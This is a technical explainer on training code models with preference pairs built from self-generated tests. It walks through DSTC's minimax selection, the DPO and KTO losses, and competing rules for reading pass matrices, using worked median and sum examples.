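# Minimax selection over self-generated tests: preference labels without human annotation, and their limits on tasks that cannot be checked

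## Preference labels, tests and the missing answer key

A preference label records that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers use these labels to train language models after the initial training on text. They collect pairs of responses, mark one in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, and adjust the model to favour responses like the chosen ones. People usually supply the labels, but code may allow a shortcut because programs can be run. A model can write several programs for a task and several tests for them, a computer can run every program on every test, and the results can determine which program is labelled better.

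*DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed minimax selection, a rule that picks a strong program and a weak one while accounting for how hard each test is to pass. DSTC stands for "Direct Preference Learning with Only Self-Generated Tests and Code". Relying only on self-generated tests is difficult because the same model writes both the tests and the programs, and its tests may be wrong.

### How a preference pair changes a model

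In the older way to train on preferences, developers first fit a reward model, a second network that learns to score responses the way people rank them. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on preference pairs.

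The derivation is short. Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. Suppose also that training aims for high scores but charges the model for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy of itself, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, at a price $\beta$. The model $\pi$ that does best under this aim satisfies

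$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and is very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report, and it gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes small:

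$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $g_w$ is the gain of the chosen response $y_w$: the logarithm of its probability under $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The gain $g_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response $y_l$. In words: compared with the reference, the chosen response should have gained more probability than the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical and every pair costs $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one has brought the cost down to about 0.63. Only the gap counts, so the loss also falls if both responses become less likely and the rejected one drops faster. (Readers who go to the DSTC paper will find the loss printed there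 without $\beta$.)

This formula does not check the label, so swapping chosen and rejected trains the model in the opposite direction. Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step weights a pair by how badly the model's current implicit scores misorder it, and they report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. When the labels are correct, the weighting focuses training on the pairs the model gets wrong. But the formula cannot distinguish a mislabelled pair from one the model has misordered, so once the model has learned from the good pairs to rank working programs above broken ones, the mislabelled pairs get the most weight.

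KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimization, needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the name and the idea from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. A training example is one response with one mark, desirable or undesirable. The loss is the expected value of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

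and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the gain of the response, measured as in DPO. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count ($\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies). The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its frozen copy, so a good response earns credit only for rising above the general drift.

Two properties of KTO matter for machine-made labels. First, it tolerates imbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and still did better than DPO. This helps with code, because KTO can use a task on which every program passes every test, while DPO cannot because there is no program to reject. Second, an example has less effect on the model as its implicit score becomes extremely high or low. A good mark therefore has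 little effect on a response that the model has come to rate very low. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it also reduces the effect of correct labels that are hard to learn. They do not think any single loss is best in every setting.

### What a test can settle

A unit test checks the smallest piece of a program that can be tested on its own, such as a single function. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 178 publications, divides a unit test into two parts. The prefix sets up the inputs and calls the function, and the oracle specifies what the function should return. For a function `max(a, b)` that returns the larger of two numbers, the prefix might call `max(3, 2)` and the oracle would require the answer 3.

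Software engineers use "oracle" more broadly for whatever decides what the correct output is, such as a formal specification, an older version of the program, or a person who judges the result. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects observed behaviour, and compare it with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right. They add that the ground truth is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so tests that are too weak are unsound. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, which tests that are too strict do not. In stating their goal, Liu and colleagues likewise assume that each task has a perfect test, which would judge every program correctly, and define good code as code that passes it. Their method has to work without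 access to that test.

Running a program on a test shows, independently of any model's opinion, only whether the program passes, not whether the test checks for the right thing. Chu and colleagues cite a checksum routine called CRC_GEN, for which model-written tests executed every statement in the code, but none of their expected values were correct.

The results of all the runs fit into a table, the pass matrix, with a row for each program, a column for each test, a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. Here are two attempts at `max`:

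| | Test 1: `max(3, 2)` should give 3 | Test 2: `max(2, 5)` should give 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Program A: returns the larger number | 1 | 1 |
| Program B: always returns the first number | 1 | 0 |

Program A is correct and has the better row. Test 1 is weak because the broken program B passes it. Only Test 2 distinguishes the two programs.

Suppose the model made a mistake while writing Test 2 and put 2 as the expected answer. Program A returns 5 and fails, while Program B returns 2 and passes. The two programs' rows in the table are now swapped, even though every run was as reliable as before. Anyone who saw only the 0s and 1s, without the code or the tests, could not tell which table came from the correct tests. A rule that prefers the program with more passes would mark B as chosen, and DPO would then train the model away from the correct program. More programs and tests provide more information,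 and the rules for reading a pass matrix use it differently, but none of them is told which programs are correct.

### Why not simply pay for labels

Judging code takes more skill and time than judging chat. A reader can often tell at once which of two replies is more polite, but to tell which of two programs is right, someone has to understand the task, read both programs closely and usually run them. Liu and colleagues say the resulting shortage of reliable preference data is the reason for their work. Writing the tests by hand is also time-consuming. Earlier surveys cited by Chu and colleagues found that unit testing takes more than 15% of development time.

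*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempts to clean up SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source projects. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in total, and OpenAI kept 500 problems. In a later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 remaining problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or the task description of 59.4% of them. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The audit covered only suspicious cases, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set, but at least 16% of the 500 problems were defective despite the earlier review.

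Its suggested replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, was no better. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, roughly 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they are so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Expert labour on this scale is hard to imagine for a training set of tens of thousands of tasks, and it does not guarantee correct tests.

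The cheap alternative is to let the model write the tests. *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) builds a training set this way. The model invents coding tasks and writes several responses to each, along with tests for each response. The pipeline runs the tests, drops every response that fails its own, and keeps one of the passing responses at random. Fine-tuning on 74,000 such examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, from 45.7% to 67.1%.

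Still, passing a model's own tests is weak evidence that a response is correct. Liu and colleagues took an already filtered dataset of about 50,000 examples from the same line of work and had a much larger outside model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, test the responses. Only 48% passed. The outside model can also write bad tests, so the true share of correct responses could be higher or lower, but its tests would have to be very poor to produce that many failures in a mostly correct dataset.

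The training helped anyway. Wei and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its examples, and imperfect programs can still teach it a good deal about answering coding requests. Preference training needs more accurate labels because it also makes the model less likely to produce the rejected response, which is harmful if that response was the correct one. The case for a better selection rule is therefore stronger for preference pairs than for imitation. A full pass matrix could provide one, since it runs each response against the tests that came with the other responses as well as its own, whereas the SelfCodeAlign pipeline uses only the response's own tests.

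### Three kinds of task

Researchers often divide tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) counts a task as verifiable when there is a definitive ground truth to compare with, as in mathematics or executable code, and as non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. Developers use the same division in training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code and, for non-verifiable tasks, a model that compares each response with a fixed reference response.

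The two-way split obscures the case that matters most here, a coding task that surely has a correct answer that nobody has written down. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the usual reward for a verifiable task as 1 if the response matches a reference answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. Without $y^*$, this reward cannot be computed, even though the task is just as definite. It is better to distinguish three kinds of task.

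Some tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a function with a test suite that its maintainers trust, come with a reliable way to check answers. Others have a definite answer but no answer key. Tasks such as writing an essay or advising a friend have no agreed answer, and two competent judges can disagree about them without either making a mistake.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also divides tasks into three classes, but by what determines the answer. It proves that a reward carries no noise from subjective disagreement if people do not irreducibly disagree about the task and an efficient procedure for verifying answers exists. When there is a trusted check, both conditions hold and the developer has the procedure. When there is an agreed answer but no key, the first condition still holds, but the developer has to rely on substitutes, which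 can be wrong even where nobody disagrees, as when a model writes a faulty test for `max`. When there is no agreed answer, the first condition fails, and the same response earns different rewards from different annotators.

The boundary between these kinds of task is blurry. The same coding task belongs to the first kind in a company with a good test suite and to the second for a researcher who has only the task description. The SWE-bench audits also suggest that many "trusted" checks are less reliable than the label implies. *Soft-SVeRL* points out that some requests are hard to classify for another reason, because a response can meet some of the stated requirements and miss others.

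The sections below follow this order. They start with code on the border between the first two kinds, where running a program reliably shows whether it passes a test, but the test itself is unreliable. Next are questions with a definite answer but nothing to run, for which a model's most frequent answer (majority voting) is often the only evidence. The last are tasks with no agreed answer, where developers fall back on rubrics (written lists of criteria) and the model's judgement of its own work.

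## How minimax selection builds a preference pair

Minimax selection turns one pass matrix into at most one preference pair. It only counts the 0s and 1s in the matrix and ignores the text of the programs and tests. Liu and colleagues present it as Algorithm 1 of the DSTC paper and report that models trained on its pairs wrote correct code more often.

### Filling the matrix

For each task, the model in training writes $J$ responses, each with a program and a test. The prompt is adapted from one by Wei and colleagues. Each test is a block of assertions, which state that a certain call should return a certain value. A program earns a 1 only if it satisfies every assertion, so one wrong expected value makes a correct program fail.

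DSTC then runs every program on every test, for $J^2$ runs in total. A test that calls `median` will crash on a program whose function is called `find_median`, so Liu and colleagues put the function or class name into the prompt to make all the responses use the same one. They remove the name before training because it could leak information about the answer and lead to overfitting.

A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, executes each combination, and $r_{jk}$ stands for the result of program $j$ on test $k$.

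### Four choices in a fixed order

Let $R_j$ be the sum of row $j$, the number of tests that program $j$ passes, and let $C_k$ be the sum of column $k$, the number of programs that pass test $k$. A test with a high $C_k$ is easy and one with a low $C_k$ is hard. With the subscripts $w$ for chosen and $l$ for rejected, as in the DPO loss, the four choices are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{chosen program:} \quad & j_w = \arg\max_j R_j \\
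\text{chosen test:} \quad & k_w = \arg\min_k C_k \quad \text{subject to } r_{j_w k} = 1 \\
\text{rejected test:} \quad & k_l = \arg\max_k C_k \quad \text{subject to } C_k < J \\
\text{rejected program:} \quad & j_l = \arg\min_j R_j \quad \text{subject to } r_{j k_l} = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests, and the chosen test is the hardest one that program passes. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails. Among the programs that fail it, the rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests overall.

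The MaxPass rule, one of the selection heuristics listed in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), chooses the program that passes the most tests. Minimax selection chooses the same program, except possibly when programs tie, and also selects a test to go with it and a response to reject.

For the chosen side, the rule selects a program and then a test. For the rejected side, it selects the test first, which makes the evidence against the rejected program as strong as the matrix allows. A program that fails a test most other programs pass is probably at fault. If the rule started from the weakest program instead, the easiest test that program fails might be one that few others pass, so the test itself would be suspect.

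Algorithm 1 does not specify how to break ties. Ties are common with few programs and tests, and some of the odd cases below depend on how an implementation breaks them.

### The median of a list

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the list has even length. The model writes four programs and four tests.

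Program c1 is correct. Program c2 does not sort the list and returns its middle element, or the later of the two middle elements if the length is even. Program c3 sorts the list but returns the later middle element of an even-length list instead of averaging the two. Program c4 returns the maximum. Three of the tests are right. Test t3 has a wrong expected value, since the median of 5, 1 and 3 is 3.

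| | t1: `[2,1,3]` gives 2 | t2: `[1,2,3,4]` gives 2.5 | t3: `[5,1,3]` gives 1 (wrong) | t4: `[7]` gives 7 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1: correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| c2: does not sort | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c3: never averages | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c4: returns the maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Programs passing** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | |

Program c1 has the largest row sum, 3, and becomes the chosen program. It passes t1, t2 and t4, whose column sums are 2, 1 and 4, so the chosen test is t2, which has the smallest sum. Test t4 is excluded as the rejected test because all four programs pass it. The rejected test is t1, which has the largest remaining column sum, 2. Programs c2 and c4 fail t1, and c4 is the rejected program because it passes fewer tests. The response made of c1 and t2 therefore ranks above the response made of c4 and t1.

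This label is right, and the wrong test, t3, has no part in the pair. Only one program passes each of t2 and t3, so they count as equally hard. But c1 fails t3, so the constraint on the chosen test rules it out. On the rejected side, t1 is selected over t3 because more programs pass it. Both exclusions happen because the programs' errors are largely independent. The expected value in t3, 1, is the result of taking the middle of the list without sorting it, and only c2 makes that mistake. If several other programs had made it too, more would have passed t3, and the label could have been reversed.

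The example also shows the advantage of the full matrix over the filter that Wei and colleagues used. If the model wrote each program together with the test of the same number, that filter uses only the diagonal of the table, where c1 passes t1 and c4 passes t4. The filter keeps both programs, and a random draw between them would pick the function that returns the maximum half the time. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) reports that CodeT, an earlier selection method, uses the whole matrix and groups programs with identical pass patterns. No two rows match in this example, so each group would contain only one program.

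When each input has exactly one correct output, as in this example, a correct program fails every test that has a wrong expected value. So if the chosen program is correct, the chosen test is correct too. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, so if the rejected test is correct, the rejected program deserves its label. The programs are therefore ordered correctly whenever the program with the most passes and the easiest test that some program fails are both correct. The algorithm cannot confirm either condition, and both can easily fail when there are very few programs and tests. Given the earlier `max` table with the mistake in Test 2, minimax selection also marks the broken program as chosen.

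Another limitation is that the rule passes over program c3, which is one branch away from a correct solution. Comparing c3 with c1 would isolate the even-length case, but the rule pairs c1 with c4 because Liu and colleagues want to widen the quality gap between the two sides. A wide gap makes the ranking more reliable, but the model learns something less specific from the pair. In an extreme case, if c4 had a syntax error and failed every test, t4 would no longer be passed by every program. It would become the rejected test, with three passes, and the pair would teach the model to prefer a working program to one that does not run.

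### Tasks that give no pair

Each of the last three choices has a constraint, and the algorithm returns "None" when no candidate satisfies it. For DPO, Liu and colleagues discard the task if any choice is "None". This rule removes only two kinds of matrix.

DPO gets a pair from every task whose matrix contains at least one 0 and one 1. If every entry is 0, the chosen program passes nothing, so there is no chosen test. A single 1 is enough to provide one, because the program with the most passes then has at least one pass. If every entry is 1, no program fails anything, so there is no rejected test. Otherwise, some test has at least one program that failed it, and that program can be rejected.

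KTO needs no pairs, so its filter can be looser. The algorithm adds the chosen response as a desirable example whenever a chosen test exists, and adds the rejected response as an undesirable example if there is one. The only tasks KTO gains are those with a matrix full of 1s. These may be easy tasks that the model always solves, or tasks for which it wrote only weak tests. If all four tests for the median had been one-element lists like t4, every program would have passed every test, and the function that returns the maximum could have entered the training data as a desirable example.

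The algorithm produces no KTO training examples from a matrix full of 0s. It could label one of the failing responses as undesirable, since KTO tolerates imbalanced data, but leaving these tasks out is sensible. When no program passes any test, the tests may all be wrong, and there is no evidence that a failing program is at fault.

The filter also lets through some tasks where all the programs have the same test results. Suppose all four programs compute the median correctly. Tests t1, t2 and t4 then have column sums of 4, and the wrong test t3 has a column sum of 0. Because t3 is the only test that any program fails, it becomes the rejected test. All four programs fail it and tie on the number of tests passed. The rejected program is therefore a correct one, and depending on how the implementation breaks ties, it may even be the chosen program.

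### Joining the program and the test

DSTC trains on whole responses, each made up of a program, a fixed piece of connecting text, and the selected test. In the median example, the model learns to prefer "c1, then t2" to "c4, then t1".

Liu and colleagues join a program and a test in each response so that the label rests on something a computer has checked. Labelling c1 alone as better than c4 would be a guess about correctness, because the tests may be wrong. In every joined pair, the constraints on the chosen test and the rejected program ensure that the chosen program passes the test beside it and the rejected program fails its own, however bad the tests are.

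The preference labels show only that the program and the test agree in one response and disagree in the other, not that either test is right. If a program should sort a list before taking its middle element but doesn't, it will still pass a test that makes the same mistake. When a program and a test disagree, either may be wrong. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main obstacle to finding rejected examples.

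Joining a program and a test in each response does help when all four programs are correct. The rejected response then contains a correct program and a wrong test, so it is worse than the chosen one, which contains a correct program and a correct test. Labels on the programs alone would have ranked one correct program above another for no reason.

The effect on training becomes clearer when the DPO gap splits into its parts. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a joined response is the probability of the program times the probability of the test given that program. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gap in gains becomes

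$$g_w - g_l = \big[g(c_1) - g(c_4)\big] + \big[g(t_2 \mid c_1) - g(t_1 \mid c_4)\big]$$

where $g$ is the gain over the reference model as before, and the connecting text counts as part of the test. The first bracket concerns which program to write and the second which test to write after it. Training can lower the loss through either one. When the same program appears on both sides, the first bracket is exactly zero, and the pair trains only the writing of tests.

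Developers mostly want better programs, but some of the training effort goes to writing tests. That skill may still be useful. Lin and colleagues found that their model was considerably worse at writing tests than programs, and later methods that use no labels, such as *ZeroCoder* (2026), deliberately train both. The question is whether joined pairs teach a model to write good tests.

### A correct test on the losing side

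Test t1 is correct, but in the example it is part of the rejected response. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so a model can lower it by making t1 less likely after c4. With $\beta = 0.1$, halving the probability of t1 after c4 and changing nothing else lowers the loss for this pair from 0.69 to 0.66, even though the model has learned nothing about medians.

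The selection rule tends to put a correct test in the rejected response. The rejected test is the easiest one that some program fails, and many other programs pass it. Those passes are convincing evidence that the rejected program is wrong, but they also suggest that the test is correct. So the more trustworthy the rejection, the more likely the rejected response contains a correct test.

The penalty on t1 applies to writing it after c4, so it does less harm to tests written after correct programs. But t1 is a good test to write after c4, because it exposes the bug. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to write tests that agree with whatever program it has just produced. Liu and colleagues measure success by the share of benchmark tasks that the model's code solves, which would not reveal this.

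Rejecting a whole program creates a similar problem, because its correct parts are penalised along with the faulty ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IterPref*, point out that DPO adds up the log-probability ratios of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rejected program, including those in correct lines. They build pairs by letting a model debug its program until it passes, and then count only the tokens on the lines that changed. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, show the same problem with KTO. In their example, a program has three correct functions and one faulty one, and ordinary KTO penalises all four. Their method tests each function separately and adds a training signal that penalises only the faulty one.

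Nechnech and colleagues report that this finer signal gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a relative improvement of 11.5% over ordinary KTO on the hard part of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks. The absolute gain is small, since the untrained model solved only 5.4% of those tasks. The result is modest evidence that penalising correct text hurts performance.

Neither remedy is easy to apply to DSTC. Nechnech and colleagues keep a function's tests only if a reference solution passes them, and DSTC has no reference solution. Wu and colleagues' approach needs two versions of one program, whereas c1 and c4 are separate attempts that may share few lines. Applied to a joined pair, their mask would also leave t1 subject to the penalty, because t1 differs from t2. A developer could exclude the rejected test from the loss, but then the model would no longer train on the agreement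 between program and test that joining is supposed to provide.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by training the two skills on separate pairs. If a program passes all the generated tests for a task, they assume that the program and the tests are correct, and they use programs that fail those tests as the rejected programs. For test writing, both sides of a pair use the same input and differ in the expected output, so a good pair would rank "`[5,1,3]` gives 3" above "`[5,1,3]` gives 1". A correct test is then no longer rejected because of the program it is paired with. However, this method requires a program that passes every test, and no program in the median table passes all four. The task would therefore produce no pairs unless the model had already corrected t3, whereas DSTC gets a correct pair from it. Lin and colleagues reduce mistakes such as the one in t3 by taking a majority vote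 over several sampled outputs.

Two findings about DPO make the rejected side of a pair more important. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the shape of the logarithm amplifies the effect of the rejected response, which can dominate training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) finds that DPO can shift probability away from the preferred response, typically when the two responses are similar, and recommends training on clearly distinct pairs. The wide quality gap in DSTC probably helps, since a strong and a weak program will often look different. But the algorithm never compares texts, and it accepts pairs in which both sides contain the same program.

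### What "minimax" means here

In game theory, a minimax choice minimizes a player's greatest possible loss. Some work on preference learning uses the word in this sense. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, builds on the Minimax Winner, a solution concept that treats learning from preferences as a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

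In DSTC, "minimax" refers to the alternating operations in the formulas (a maximum, a minimum, a maximum and a minimum). There is no opponent, since the model writes all the programs and tests before selection begins and doesn't write any test to defeat a particular program. The rule also doesn't limit how wrong a label can be.

A true worst-case rule, which scores each program by its worst test result and picks the program with the highest score, would work badly on this kind of matrix. In the median table every program fails at least one test, so all four score 0 and the correct program ties with the one that returns the maximum. A single wrong test would give every correct program a score of 0. DSTC counts passes instead, so c1 wins despite failing t3.

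*Code-A1* (2026) sets up a real contest between programs and tests by training one model to write code and another to write tests that the code will fail. A test writer rewarded only for failures could succeed by writing impossible tests, so *Code-A1* also rewards tests for being valid. DSTC puts no such pressure on its tests. A test that no program can pass gets a column of zeros, which keeps it from becoming the chosen test. It can become the rejected test only if each of the other tests also gives every program the same result.

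## Other ways to read the pass matrix

Minimax selection uses MaxPass to pick the chosen program, which is the one with the largest row sum $R_j = \sum_k r_{jk}$. Several code-generation systems used this rule before DSTC, which contributed the way the tests and the rejected program are selected. Most rival rules replace this first step and often give a different program for the same 0s and 1s.

### Where counting passes goes wrong

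*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the task is to return the sum of two numbers. The model has written four programs and five tests, and two of each are wrong.

| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 (wrong) | u5 (wrong) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| s2: correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| s3: wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| s4: wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
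| **Programs passing** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | |

MaxPass picks s3, which gets two of its four passes from the wrong tests. Minimax selection then compounds the mistake by producing a pair that ranks a wrong program with a wrong test above a wrong program with a correct test. The hardest test s3 passes is u5, which is wrong, and the easiest test that any program fails is u2, which is correct and which only s4 fails. In the median example from the previous section, the rule worked because the one wrong test helped a program that passed few other tests.

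### Programs that support one another

Programs s1 and s2 have identical rows. Correct programs for a well-defined task should all behave alike, whereas wrong programs can go wrong in many ways, so a large group of identical rows is some evidence of correctness. MBR-EXEC, named after minimum Bayes risk, uses only this evidence. If $G_j$ is the number of programs whose row is identical to row $j$, counting $j$ itself, the rule is

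$$\text{choose } \arg\max_j G_j$$

It picks s1 or s2 for the sum task. It is no help for the median task, where no two rows match.

AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, groups programs by the values they return. The model supplies inputs without expected answers, so a wrong expected answer cannot mislead the rule. Liu, Xue and colleagues, in *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, take the same precaution by extracting the inputs from generated tests and comparing only what the programs return. (Accounts of MBR-EXEC differ on whether it compares returned values or passes and failures. The formula above uses passes and failures.)

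Comparing returned values distinguishes programs that fail the same test in different ways, which the pass matrix records as identical 0s. The effect is clearest in a softer version of the rule, which scores each program by the average share of tests on which the sampled programs get the same pass/fail result as it does. In the median table, the correct program c1 scores 0.625. Program c3, which never averages the two middle values, scores 0.75, as does c4, which returns the maximum. Program c4 scores high because it fails some of the same tests as other programs. If the rule compares returned values on the same four inputs, c4 drops to last place with 0.44. Program c3 still comes first with 0.63, ahead of c1 with 0.56, because it resembles the other attempts more than the correct program does.

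CodeT combines the size of the group with the number of tests it passes:

$$\text{choose } \arg\max_j \; G_j R_j$$

For the sum task, s1 and s2 score 2 × 3 = 6, s3 scores 4 and s4 scores 2. For the median task, every group has one member, so CodeT reduces to MaxPass and picks c1. CodeT gets both examples right, but multiplication is only one of many ways to combine group size with the number of tests passed. CodeT does not explain why adding a second program to a group should raise its score as much as doubling the number of tests passed.

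### Programs and tests that grade each other

All the rules so far give every test equal weight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, instead adapt the idea behind PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the rank of the pages linking to them. A program earns more for passing a trusted test, and a test earns more trust when good programs pass it. Every program and test starts with a score of 1, and each round updates the scores with

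$$
\begin{aligned}
S_t(c_j) &= (1-d)\,S_{t-1}(c_j) + d \sum_k r_{jk}\, S_{t-1}(t_k) \\
S_t(t_k) &= (1-d)\,S_{t-1}(t_k) + d \sum_j r_{jk}\, S_{t-1}(c_j)
\end{aligned}
$$

Zhang and colleagues run ten rounds with $d = 0.85$, but two rounds with $d = 0.5$ are enough to show the effect on the median task. After one round the programs score 2.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.0, the same order as their pass counts. After two rounds they score 3.5, 2.5, 2.75 and 1.75. The near miss c3 is now ahead of c2, although each passes two tests, because c3 passes t1, which two programs pass, while c2 passes the wrong test t3, which no other program passes. The scores grow every round, so only their order and proportions are meaningful.

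This finer ranking is useful for building preference pairs, which need a reliable order at both the top and the bottom. For each HumanEval problem, Zhang and colleagues sampled 15 programs and 15 tests and compared the resulting rankings with the programs' true accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.86 for mutual scoring, 0.77 for counting passes and 0.61 for accepting only programs that pass every test. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on pairs built in each way. Its HumanEval score rose from 31.5% to 42.1% with mutual scoring, and to 37.2% when the pairs matched the program with the most passes against the one with the fewest. Random pairs lowered the score to 21.3%, so the gain came from the labels, not from extra practice with code.

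The pairs of most-passed and least-passed programs are close to DSTC's, but DSTC requires the rejected program to fail an easy test, and it also trains on the tests. A larger model, DeepSeekCoder-v2, wrote all the programs and tests in this experiment, so the 1.3-billion-parameter model was not trained on its own output. The comparison is a reason to doubt MaxPass as a first step, but it did not measure minimax selection itself. *MineValiCoder* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mutual score to select a final program, after discarding tests whose expected output the model does not reproduce when it works out the answer again.

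Mutual scoring still picks s3 for the sum task, however many rounds it runs. It trusts tests that many programs pass, even though a test that every program passes cannot help to rank them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, weight tests by how well they separate correct programs from wrong ones. They define the discriminative power of test $k$ as

$$\delta_k = P(\text{pass } k \mid \text{correct program}) - P(\text{pass } k \mid \text{wrong program})$$

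A test is informative if $\delta_k$ is positive and misleading if it is negative. The weights that give the strongest guarantee of ranking a correct program near the top are proportional to $\delta_k$ for informative tests and zero for all others.

Computing $\delta_k$ directly requires knowing which programs are correct. ACES avoids this by setting one test aside and ranking the programs by their passes on all the others. It then takes a program that passes the held-out test and one that fails it, and asks how often the ranking puts the passing program higher, counting a tie as half. This fraction, $A_k$, comes from the pass matrix alone. Sun and colleagues prove that on average

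$$A_k - \tfrac12 = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p_k(1-p_k)}\left(A^{(-k)} - \tfrac12\right)\delta_k$$

where $\pi$ is the share of programs that are correct, $p_k$ is the share that pass test $k$, and $A^{(-k)}$ is the chance that the remaining tests rank a correct program above a wrong one. If the remaining tests do better than a coin flip, $A_k$ exceeds one half exactly when the held-out test is informative. The simpler version of the method, ACES-C, sets the weight of each test to

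$$w_k = \max\left(0,\, A_k - \tfrac12\right) p_k (1-p_k)$$

and picks the program with the largest weighted number of passes.

For the median task, the wrong test t3 has $A_k = 1/6$ and gets a weight of zero. Only t2 gets a positive weight, and only c1 passes it. With four programs this result is partly luck, because the correct test t1 scores exactly one half and also gets a weight of zero.

The method fails on the sum task. Leaving out u3, which every program passes, the tests have discriminative powers of 1, ½, −1 and −½, which average zero. ACES-C relies on the assumption that this average is above $2\sqrt{\ln 2/m}$ for $m$ tests, or about 0.07 for 500 tests. Here it gives weight to one correct test and one wrong one, and picks s3. A second version, ACES-O, starts from the same rankings but adjusts the weights repeatedly, and its definition does not rely on this assumption.

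Sun and colleagues tested the rules on about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The figures are the percentage of problems for which the top-ranked program was correct:

| Rule | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR-EXEC | 73.0 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| CodeT | 78.1 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| MaxPass | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| ACES-C | 82.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
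| ACES-O | 84.2 | 74.4 | 72.4 |

MBPP is another set of short Python problems. MaxPass comes third on two benchmarks and last on the other, and weighting the tests adds a few points. Sun and colleagues also argue that some wrong tests are worth keeping because correct programs pass them more often than wrong programs do. That can only happen when correct programs behave differently from one another, so a wrong test is never informative when each input has one right answer.

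### A probability for each group

B4, the rule that Chen and colleagues propose, assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, while a wrong program passes a correct test with probability $\theta_1$ and a wrong test with probability $\theta_0$. For each group of programs with identical rows, B4 computes the probability, given the whole matrix, that the group is the correct one. If it is, the tests it passes are correct and the others are wrong.

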